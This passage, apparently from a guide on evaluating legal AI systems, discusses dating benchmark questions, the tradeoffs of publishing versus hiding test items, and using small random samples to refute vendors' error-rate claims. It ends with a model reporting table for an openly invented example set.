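Stating a date in each question prevents most of this. *Legal Research Bench* does so wherever the law may change, and tells the model to answer as of that date. The key then stays correct, but over time the question comes to test past law. Even a dated key can become wrong if a court later withdraws the judgment behind it, as happened in India with the ruling on specific performance. To test advice on current law, somebody has to keep writing new questions. Guha, Zhang and colleagues give the example of eviction, where the rules vary so much that a proper test might need a new version for every US county every year.

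### Publishing the items or hiding them

Hiding a test's questions makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench. Each question took about four hours, so contamination could undermine some 1,650 hours of work. Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, publishes five questions, licenses another 200 and keeps 208 private. Only the private questions count towards its public ranking, so outsiders can't check the questions that determine it.

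Outsiders therefore have five questions from which to judge the rest. Even if all five are sound, as many as 45% of the others could be flawed, because five questions drawn at random from such a set would all be sound about 5% of the time. At least one other attorney reviewed every question, which is a good reason for some confidence, but outsiders can't repeat that review. Gema and colleagues could find faults in MMLU because its questions were public, but outsiders can't check these questions in the same way.

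One question with a faulty marking guide could change which model ranks first. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, or 116 correct answers out of 208, and the next three models each had 55.29%, or 115 correct answers.

Comparing a model's scores on the licensed and private questions is a partial check for leaks. A model trained on the 200 licensed questions would probably score higher on them than on the 208 private ones. But the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

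NitiBench+ publishes far more of its material, with 498 public cases, 500 hidden ones for the ranking and 672 in reserve. Outsiders can check the public answer keys and roughly estimate the error rate in the hidden ones, since the same process produced both. A team with 120 items could publish a random 40. If outside lawyers found no faults in those, the error rate in the whole set would probably be below about 7%.

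A neutral body could also hold the questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), NIST announced a programme in July that accepts datasets from researchers and other experts, keeps them from model developers and runs the tests itself. A legal team could have models tested on its questions this way without releasing them, but it would still need outside lawyers to check the answer keys.

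### What a small set does well

People who run a small test set can read every wrong answer. Systems A and B gave 75 wrong answers between them, on 54 different items. At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer could read them all in about 12.5 hours. A system that scored 65% on the 7,537 questions in LEXam would give about 2,600 wrong answers, which would take about 440 hours to read.

Reading the mistakes can be more useful than knowing the score. If most of B's ten errors in criminal law came from one repealed statute, its developers could probably fix them by giving it the current text. If B had misread the facts in ten different ways, they would have a much harder problem. The lawyer who reads the mistakes also catches errors in the answer key, since she has to decide whether each of the system's answers was really wrong.

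A small set can also refute a sweeping claim. If a company says that its tool never invents a case, one confirmed invention disproves the claim, even if the tester chose an untypical question. Thomson Reuters marketed its tool as "avoiding" hallucinations. Taken literally, that claim is false even by the company's own figure of 10% errors, if any of those errors were hallucinations.

Refuting a claim about a rate takes some arithmetic. Suppose a company says that its system gets at most 1% of questions on German civil law wrong. A team draws 20 provisions at random and writes one question on each, and lawyers confirm that three of the system's answers are clearly wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of three or more errors would be

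1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The claim is almost certainly false, at least for questions written in this way. Suppose another lawyer then shows that one of the three answers was defensible. The chance of two or more errors is 1.7%, so the refutation still holds. If only one error remained, the chance would be 18%, and the company's claim could easily be true.

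If the team had chosen the 20 questions because they looked like traps, instead of drawing them at random, three errors would still disprove "never" but would be poor evidence of the overall error rate. Confirming the company's claim would take far more work than refuting it, because it would require about 300 random questions with no errors.

### What to report

Readers can judge how far a score applies only if the team describes how it built the set. The audit by Akarajaradwong and colleagues showed that many teams leave out basic facts such as the date of the law. The whole description of the invented set fits in a short table. The review figures are also invented.

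| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended scope | Similar questions that this team might have written; not a random sample |
| Source and selection rule | Commentary notes; ten cases chosen by hand in each of six areas; disputed points left out |
| Reviewers and agreement | Two specialists per area; both passed 114 of 140 drafts, one passed 16, neither passed 10 (kappa 0.49) |
| Items dropped | 20 drafts: 12 on disputed law, 8 with a doubtful key |
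| Date of the law | 1 December 2026, stated in every item |
| Seed cases | 60, with two items each |
| Raw counts | A: 78 of 120; B: 87 of 120; only A right on 12, only B right on 21 |
| 95% intervals | A: 54% to 74%, allowing for related items; B's lead: −2 to 17 points, without that allowance |

A team that hides its questions can still publish each system's result on every item, labelled only with an item number, a seed-case number and the area of law. Other researchers could then recalculate the intervals and compare the systems item by item.
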